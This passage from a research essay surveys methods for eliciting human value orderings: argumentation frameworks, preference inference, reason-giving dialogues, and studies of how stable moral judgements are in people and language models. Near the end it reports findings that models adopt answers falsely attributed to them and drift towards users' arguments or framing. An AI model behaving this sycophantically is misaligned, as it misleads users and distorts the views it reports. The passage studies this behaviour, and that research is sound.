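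Weights are also hard to interpret because they depend on the units. If we measure fuel in units twice as large, the sustainability scores become −1.0 and −0.6. With the same weights of 2 and 1, the totals are −4.6 for the city route and −4.8 for the motorway, so the driver's choice reverses. Saying that efficiency matters twice as much as sustainability is therefore meaningless unless we know how each is measured, whereas a VAF can rank efficiency above sustainability without units because it ignores amounts.

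### Adding amounts to a VAF

Atkinson and Bench-Capon handle amounts by dividing them into cases. They model the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. People who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but in one account of the experiments, about half of people reject offers below 30% of the sum.

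In the model, the second player sets a threshold below which an offer is insulting. Suppose the threshold is 30% and this player ranks contentment above money. They accept an offer of 31% because it promotes money and does not insult them. They reject 29% because accepting it would demote their contentment. Their value ordering is the same in both cases, and the threshold determines which values accepting the offer would affect.

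However, the model treats all insulting offers alike. Someone who turns down 29% of £10 might well accept 29% of £1 million, which is £290,000. To represent this, the modeller would need another threshold that depends on the total.

Another technique is to treat different amounts of one value as separate values. In Atkinson and Bench-Capon's model of a farmer ferrying animals and seeds across a river, returning to an earlier position is a serious setback to progress and carrying something back is a minor one, and the farmer's value ordering ranks the two separately. The driver could likewise rank a large fuel saving above a small time saving, and a large time saving above both.

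The extra detail makes the ordering harder to find. If efficiency and sustainability each have a small, medium and large level, the six levels can be combined into one ranking in 20 ways that keep each value's own levels in order. Identifying the right ranking takes at least five yes-or-no answers in the worst case, whereas one answer can settle the order of two values without levels. Someone also has to decide where a small saving ends and a medium one begins.

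In 2009, Sanjay Modgil proposed a more flexible approach, the *extended argumentation framework*, in which an argument can attack an attack between two other arguments. The preference "efficiency matters more than sustainability" becomes an argument that blocks the fuel argument's attack on the time argument. The opposite preference is also an argument, and the two preferences attack each other. Atkinson and Bench-Capon explain that a modeller can rewrite the result as an ordinary framework by adding arguments such as "A defeats B".

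This approach could handle amounts if the driver added an argument such as "the time saving is too small to matter on this trip", which would block the time argument's attack for that trip only. The framework would record the driver's judgement and let someone else challenge it, but it wouldn't calculate when a saving is too small.

### What behaviour cannot settle

A method that learns weights also has difficulty when two values usually go together. In the other simulation from 2026, drivers chose routes through part of Shanghai's road network according to sustainability, comfort and efficiency. Roads that save time often save fuel too. One simulated driver's true weights on the three values were 0, 0.33 and 0.67, but the algorithm estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. The estimate still reproduced the driver's chosen routes and agreed with the driver's true preferences in 95% of comparisons between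 random routes. Observing more of the same trips would not reveal that this driver gives sustainability no weight.

The method recovered the ranking of the weights more reliably than the weights themselves. In all six cases where the driver's three weights were different, the average estimates were in the right order. This is encouraging for anyone who needs only an ordering, but the method does not guarantee it. The conditions were also favourable, because the simulated drivers always chose optimally and the algorithm had their complete decision rule instead of a sample of trips.

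Real people make mistakes, which makes their preferences even harder to infer. A traveller who always takes the slow road may enjoy the scenery, or may want to arrive quickly and wrongly believe that the road is fast. *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, 2018) shows that any behaviour fits many combinations of a reward and a theory of how the person pursues it. For example, someone who perfectly maximises a reward behaves exactly like someone who perfectly minimises its opposite. It also shows that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because some absurd combinations are about as simple as the sensible one. An observer has to bring in assumptions about human error from elsewhere.

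Some ambiguities are harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out which changes to a reward leave various kinds of data unchanged. Some of these changes don't affect the best course of action in the same environment, but do matter in a different one. Similarly, the Shanghai estimate is good enough for recommending ordinary routes, but could go wrong if electric cars broke the link between speed and fuel use.

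Argumentation methods also miss some information, such as the order of values that never clash in the framework. FIND AUDIENCE and the examination game both rely on the strong assumption that the person makes no errors in working out what their ordering implies.

### What reasons add

When several explanations fit the same choice, asking for the person's reasons can distinguish between them. Asking the traveller why they take the slow road may be enough to tell whether they love the scenery or are mistaken about the road's speed. *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil, 2024) gives an example in which an AI assistant offers a user a beach holiday in Dubai or Miami. The user chooses Miami and, when the assistant asks why, replies that Dubai has unethical labour practices, according to Amnesty International.

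A reward model that describes holidays by price, weather and landscape could not have learned this from the choice. It would have to attribute the choice to a feature it does represent, perhaps a slight difference in the weather, and might then recommend another resort with the same labour practices. The assistant can identify the missing feature from the reason.

The reasons people give can also show whether they disagree about facts or values. Atkinson and Bench-Capon describe PARMENIDES, an online tool that presented a government policy as a chain of claims about the current situation, the action, its results and the values it would promote. Members of the public could reject any part of the chain. Unlike a vote for or against the policy, their responses could therefore distinguish opponents who doubted that the policy would work from those who rejected its aim.

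A third benefit is that a person can check the reasoning. In one example about speeding, the government can install cameras, which intrude on privacy, or educate motorists, which costs money. Atkinson and Bench-Capon claim that someone who ranks freedom first, followed by budget, life and compliance with the law, would choose education. But this person ranks budget above both life and compliance, so the objection about cost defeats both arguments for education. The right conclusion is to do nothing, and education wins only if life ranks above budget. A careful reader can find this mistake by hand, which is rarely possible with a neural network's reward.

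The example also shows how much work it takes to build a framework. To model a choice between two measures, the modellers had to specify eight possible states of the world, six combinations of actions by the government, motorists and chance, four values and ten arguments. A language model could now draft much of this in minutes, but someone would still have to check that the people in the dispute recognise the arguments and understand the value labels in the same way.

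Inferring values from reasons also faces the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because giving a reason is itself behaviour, and interpreting it requires a theory of how people explain themselves. If Haidt is right about intuition, for example, the holidaymaker may simply have wanted to go to Miami and found a respectable reason afterwards.

We can draw predictions from a person's reason for a choice that we can't draw from the choice alone. Someone who rejects Dubai because of its labour practices should also reject a cheaper and sunnier resort with the same practices, and should reconsider Dubai if the practices improve. If they do neither, the stated reason probably wasn't what moved them. The Dutch energy survey did not test this, although written reasons did bring its estimates closer to human judgement.

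### Dialogues in which a person defends a ranking

Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues want AI systems to reason with their users in inquiry dialogues. The participants pool what they know, build arguments together and may attack their own arguments, whereas a persuader tries to win. The system also learns the user's values from their answers, so that it can follow them in later decisions.

In this kind of dialogue, unlike in the position game, a declared preference can itself be challenged. In the main example, a user proposes to make abortion illegal because all humans have a right to life. The system objects that this would violate a woman's right to choose. The user answers that the right to life takes precedence, which blocks the objection. The system then asks why, and the user's original claim loses its support until the user gives an argument for the preference. The system can ask this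 because the dialogue treats preferences as arguments, much as Modgil's extended frameworks do.

Requiring users to defend a preference could expose one they invented only to rescue a conclusion. It could also show that a ranking applies to fewer cases than it first appeared to. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues imagine that the same user supports the death penalty. When the system points out the conflict, the user limits the right to life to people who have not killed anyone. A VAF would have recorded only that life ranks above choice, and could have applied this ranking to cases where the user rejects it.

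At some point, though, the system has to stop asking for a defence. It can ask "why?" about any argument a user offers for a preference, and many users will eventually reply that one thing simply matters more to them. On Perelman's and Searle's accounts, they have made no error. If the system withdrew support from every undefended preference, it would treat a basic commitment as a failure to answer. It would also favour articulate users, whose rankings may be no firmer than anyone else's.

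Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues accept that some conflicts between rights have no resolution. In their example, the system then turns to consequences, presenting studies that link a woman's right to choose with lower poverty in developing countries. They say that the system should explore the user's ethical views without trying to persuade. But the system's choice of which evidence to present and which preferences to question can influence the user's ranking. If it questioned users only when they favored one side of a conflict, the dialogue would be persuasion in practice. To guard against this, the system could question both sides equally and record the user's ranking before presenting any evidence.

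The proposal is a research plan, not a working system. By 2024, researchers had built some of the formal parts, including dialogues that handle incomplete arguments and, separately, dialogues in which people argue about preferences. Nobody had combined them in an inquiry dialogue proven to reach the conclusions that the participants' shared information supports. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues also wanted argument patterns designed for ethics and a strategy for choosing the next question.

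According to the plan, language models' weaknesses in reasoning and long conversations were major obstacles. Models have since improved greatly at both, so the main difficulties are now in designing the dialogue. The same three researchers have released EthiX, a dataset for training models to recognise patterns of argument in ethical debates. The recent adaptive questionnaires from Bose and colleagues and from Xu and colleagues choose questions efficiently, but neither asks users to defend their answers.

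## Whether an elicited ordering stays the same

Suppose a voter ranks equality above enterprise in one dialogue and enterprise above equality in another a month later. She may have made a random error, such as misreading a question or guessing on a close call. The context may have changed, perhaps because the second dialogue opened with a story about a struggling shop. She may have thought it over and changed her mind. Or she may have had no ranking to begin with, and each dialogue led her to form one.

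The two rankings alone don't show which explanation is right, but further evidence could:

| Explanation | What we would expect to see | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Changes in both directions, mostly on close calls, and no more common after a long gap than a short one | Ask the same question at least three times, at different intervals |
| Change of context | The old answer returns when the old context does | Vary the wording, order or setting at random |
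| Considered change of mind | The new answer lasts, the person can give a reason for it, and related answers change too | Ask again later, and ask about new cases where the same reason applies |
| Ordering formed by the questioning | The ordering depends on which dialogue the person had, and fits later choices better than earlier ones | Record choices beforehand, then assign people to different dialogues at random |

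### Asking the same moral question again

Most of the evidence comes from studies, such as the kidney study mentioned earlier, that repeat questions about particular cases. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and how many elderly dependents they had. In the larger of two studies, the researchers analysed answers from 52 people who had each answered at least 300 questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, in varying positions on the screen.

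People gave their own most common answer at least 99% of the time on three easy pairs, and 86–88% of the time on three pairs on which participants disagreed with each other. Only five of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

Answers that score 86% are less consistent than that figure suggests. Someone who chose by coin toss at all twenty presentations would score about 59%, because whichever patient they chose more often would count as their usual choice. If a person gives their usual answer 86% of the time, two of their answers picked at random will differ about a quarter of the time.

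Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes, since on the hard pairs people took longer when they departed from their usual answer. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain them either, since one of the easy pairs also differed on all five features. The changes were more clearly linked to how close the choice was. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave each feature, and found that people switched more often when the two patients' weighted totals were close. This result is partly circular because the estimates used the answers to the repeated pairs, so repeatedly switching on a pair pulls its estimated totals together.

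Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, removed the circularity by estimating the weights only from the other questions. They still found that people switched answers more often on close calls. Their study covered 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions. On average, they departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time.

Keswani and colleagues conclude that the changes are not just random noise, partly because they depend on how difficult the person finds the choice. But random error would produce the same link, because even with fixed preferences, the Bradley-Terry model predicts the most switching when two options have nearly equal scores.

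Models fitted separately to each session give better evidence of real change. The further apart two sessions were, the less the same person's models agreed, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). Random errors at a constant rate would lower agreement equally for neighbouring and distant sessions.

The overall level of disagreement is harder to interpret. In the larger study by Boerstler and colleagues, models from different sessions with the same person agreed on about 80% of possible comparisons, while models of different people agreed on 73%. The researchers also simulated people who followed a strict ranking of the features and never made a mistake. Models of the same simulated person agreed on only 89%, so a session of 60 answers is too short to recover even a perfectly stable ordering exactly. The nine-point gap between real and simulated people could reflect changing preferences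 or ordinary mistakes.

Keswani and colleagues also found that some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. These participants may have been tired, or they may have been working out what mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should ignore the change in the first case and follow it in the second, but that choices alone can't show which occurred.

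Another 153 participants had both unstable answers and unstable models. They appeared to change their weights a great deal, with a correlation of 0.74 between the session number and the total shift since the first session. However, this total adds up the size of every change from one session to the next, so it would rise even if errors alone made the estimated weights fluctuate.

These participants were also harder to predict. One kind of model, trained on each person's own choices, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for them than for the steadiest group. In three of four tests, its errors also increased with the number of questions since training. Random error makes anyone harder to predict, but it wouldn't make the model's errors increase over time unless people became more careless. So some of these people's preferences probably shifted within two weeks.

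*How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) tested whether people have reasons for changing their answers. In six dilemmas, 288 participants rated whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five, then rated the same dilemmas again about a week later. On average, 49% of ratings changed and 14% moved to the other side of the scale. The share that switched sides ranged from 8% to 20% across the dilemmas.

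When 241 of the participants returned for a third round, the odds of switching sides on the scale were about five times as high for those who had already switched once. Considered changes of mind should usually last, but random error could produce this pattern. If everyone had a fixed view but reported the opposite 8% of the time, two answers from the same person would differ about 15% of the time, and half of those who had switched would switch back in the next round.

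Only about 16% of participants said that thinking about or discussing a dilemma had changed their view, and they accounted for 17–19% of the changes, barely more than their share. Questionnaires about open-minded and reflective thinking hardly predicted who would change. Considered changes therefore seem rare over a week in which nobody challenges the person's view, but they may be more common in a dialogue where the other party challenges it.

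These three studies measure judgements about cases, not value orderings that a questioner has elicited through argument. Either can change without the other. Someone could switch from ranking life first to ranking property first and still say that Hal may take the insulin. Someone else could change their mind about a kidney patient because they now doubt the medical forecast, without changing their values. But when an ordering depends on a single close verdict, it is no more stable than that verdict. If a person chooses the ownership argument over the replacement argument 86% of the time, two elicitations will produce opposite orderings of life and property about a quarter of the time.

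### Ranking the values themselves

The psychologist Milton Rokeach measured values more directly by asking people to rank a list of them by importance. At Michigan State University in 1966, Hollen gave students two such lists and retested them after seven weeks. Such rankings generally correlate strongly with the same person's later ones. Agreement with general moral statements is less consistently stable. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite two studies of a questionnaire that covers five moral concerns, including fairness and loyalty. The correlations between first and second answers were 0.68–0.82 in one study and 0.46–0.75 in the other.

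A high correlation between two orderings can hide the changes that matter most in a dispute. If someone swaps the top two of ten values and leaves the other eight in place, the usual rank correlation between the old and new orderings is still 0.99, but the swap reverses which attacks succeed when those two values conflict. Researchers testing whether an ordering is stable should therefore report how often each pair of values changes places.

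Rokeach also changed people's rankings, using a procedure called self-confrontation. He told students who had ranked freedom high and equality low that they cared about freedom for themselves but not for other people (Brown, 1972, *Attitude Change and Values*). Students who went through the procedure later ranked both equality and freedom higher.

An audience in a VAF can consistently rank freedom first and equality last, although psychologists often describe messages like this one as showing people an inconsistency. The message worked by giving the students an unflattering interpretation of their ranking. A questioner who does the same adds an argument to the dispute rather than exposing a contradiction in the responder's position.

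Confronting people with their values may not reliably rearrange those values. *Genetically Modified Foods, Personal Values, Perceptions of Morality* reports a later self-confrontation experiment at Washington State University. One group's scores changed on power and on a broader measure of concern for others, but its other values and overall orientation did not change. The topic and questionnaire were different from Rokeach's, so this isn't a direct replication.

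Even a neutral request for reasons can change how people rate their values. In *Values as truisms*, Maio and Olson (1998) proposed that people share many values without questioning them, and so have few arguments ready to support them. In their experiments, people rated particular values differently after analysing their reasons for them, but not when the researchers supplied supporting reasons.

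The experiments measured ratings, so the order of the values need not have changed. But the result suggests that asking for reasons in an examination dialogue could change the ordering being elicited. Among people who readily adapt their behaviour to social situations, ratings made after the analysis also predicted related attitudes less well than ratings made before it.

Preparing a defence can also make a value harder to change. Bernard, Maio and Olson (2003), in *The vulnerability of values to attack*, found that people who had prepared a defence of equality were less persuaded by a later message against it than people who had not. A party in the position game builds a defence in much the same way. If the party gives the same ordering a month later, the game may have produced both the ordering and its stability.

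### Whether a questioner can steer the result

People assigned at random to different dialogues should end up with similar orderings on average if dialogue only reveals an ordering they already have, and with different orderings if dialogue forms them. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment close to this test, although it measured two moral inclinations instead of a full ordering.

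First, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of two chatbots and judged it again. The researchers had instructed one chatbot to reason from moral rules and the other from overall consequences. Two weeks later, the participants judged the dilemmas alone again.

Each chatbot moved people towards its own approach. Right after the discussions, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in how inclined they were to follow rules and by 0.98 in how inclined they were to weigh consequences. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. The groups had been alike at the start, so the chatbots almost certainly caused these differences.

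Lyu and colleagues take the lasting effect as a sign that participants internalised the arguments. Some may instead have remembered what they concluded about the same 20 dilemmas, but memory is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in a second experiment the shifts also affected how people evaluated public policies. Either way, the chatbots had moved the two groups in different directions, and both groups kept much of their new inclination. An ordering that lasts for two weeks after a dialogue may therefore still be a product of that dialogue.

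These chatbots argued for a principle, which a neutral questioner would not do. But a questioner can steer the result just by choosing what to ask. Suppose that when a party considers each pair of values separately, it favours equality over enterprise, enterprise over health, and health over equality. No ordering fits all three preferences. If declared preferences are binding, the party's first two answers determine the third by transitivity:

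| First two comparisons | Resulting order, from highest to lowest |
|---|---|
| Equality or enterprise; enterprise or health | Equality, enterprise, health |
| Enterprise or health; health or equality | Enterprise, health, equality |
| Health or equality; equality or enterprise | Health, equality, enterprise |

The questioner can make any of the three values rank first by choosing the order of the questions, without asking a leading one, much as the order of replies affects the result of the position game. To prevent this, the questioner could ask about all three pairs before making any answer binding. If the answers form a cycle, the party has no settled ordering of these values, and the questioner should record that.

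A defender of dialogue could reply that an ordering reached by reflection deserves more authority than whatever the person would have said at the start. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong describe reflective equilibrium, a method in moral philosophy in which people compare their judgements about cases with their general principles and revise either until the two fit together. The result may differ from their first opinions, but that doesn't count against it. On Searle's view, there may be no earlier ordering to preserve.

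This is a good reply when someone changes their mind after hearing a relevant argument and seeing what their first answer implied. But the participants in the chatbot experiment also reflected, on 20 dilemmas each, and their final views depended on which chatbot they had talked to. Reflection gives an ordering more authority if the person would have reached much the same ordering with a different, equally fair questioner. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the best arguments on each side and varying the questioner and the order of the arguments. If the orderings still differ, each is only one of several the person might have endorsed.

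### Language models as respondents

Such tests are easier to run on language models, because researchers can start every conversation afresh and change one thing at a time. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen, 2026) separated random variation from the effect of context, using dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a conflict. Models changed their verdicts 4–13% of the time when the question stayed exactly the same. Superficial edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, which is within that range, while telling the same story from another person's point of view changed 24.3%. The format of the question had an even larger effect, and a model gave the same verdict in all three formats only 35.7% of the time.

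Morally irrelevant details can also shift models' moral judgements. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Zhang (2026) found that inserting unrelated emotional images or stories could shift these judgements by more than 30%, even in clear-cut cases.

These studies concern verdicts, but *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a ranking of values could explain models' choices at all. Five models chose the worse of two wrongs, each violating one of seven moral principles, such as fairness or loyalty. Each model judged six groups of cases, with each group presented in two orders, which made 60 sets of choices in total.

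In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's more probable choices fitted a single ranking. Random choices would do so in only about one set in 416, so the model's choices were far from random. But the ranking was rarely stable. In 26 of 30 comparisons, reversing the order in which the two wrongs appeared produced a different ranking or different violations of transitivity. In one case, the reversal moved physical harm from the worst of the seven wrongs to the second least bad for the model Grok.

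When Wasson and colleagues combined each model's 12 sets of choices, four of the five models appeared to have a clear ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. But for three of those four, the combined ranking matched none of the 12 separate sets. Averaging a person's answers over several sessions could likewise produce an ordering that the person never held. The models had to answer without first reasoning step by step, so the results may not apply to models that reason first.

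Models' priorities also depend on whether the questions are abstract or concrete. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, gave ten models a standard values questionnaire and then specific conflicts. All ten models gave benevolence and tradition higher priority in the conflicts than in the questionnaire, and nine gave power and conformity lower priority. The models also changed their priorities when the researchers told them to argue for one side, but this is weak evidence of instability, since a lawyer would do the same for a client.

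Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, inferred one set of value preferences from models' short answers to everyday dilemmas and another from longer answers in which the models had to present the arguments for their preferred values first. The two sets correlated only weakly, which weakens the case for inferring a model's ordering from its arguments. The models were small and much weaker than current ones, but *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, notes that models' answers to questionnaires often differ from the values they express in open conversation.

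Counterarguments can also move a model's position. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, tested eight models on 78 moral dilemmas with a seven-point scale. On average, a model moved 30–50% of the way towards the position an argument supported when that position was one or two points from its own, but only 7–24% of the way when it was at least four points away.

In another experiment, Wang and Koch told each model that it had previously given an answer it had not favoured. GPT-4o adopted that answer 90% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4 12% of the time. The researchers then argued for the model's original view. Seven of the eight models kept 26–47% of the answers they had adopted, and the eighth, an older and smaller model, kept 86%.

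Wang and Koch compare this to the way people defend positions they have committed to. But the counterargument came in a new conversation that repeated the false claim, so the model may have just accepted the claim again. The experiment still shows that a respondent can defend a position that came entirely from the questioner. A questioner would rarely know that a person was doing this, because nobody would have recorded the person's view beforehand.

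How readily a model changes its view also depends on whether the models answer simultaneously or in turn. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had pairs of models debate 1,000 everyday dilemmas. When both models answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in only 0.6–3.1% of dilemmas. When the models took turns, its verdicts depended strongly on earlier answers. Models that disagreed at first but later agreed also came to cite more of the same values. Their stated values may have led them to agree, or they may have adjusted those values to justify the new verdict.

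Training that makes a model less sensitive to the order of options can also make it more likely to accept the user's framing. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model trained to argue about moral questions. After training, reversing the order of the options changed 6.6% of its verdicts on highly ambiguous dilemmas, down from 14.3%. But the model accepted the user's framing of a problem in 7.5% of cases, up from 5.2%. A questioner who only reordered the options would have missed this increase.
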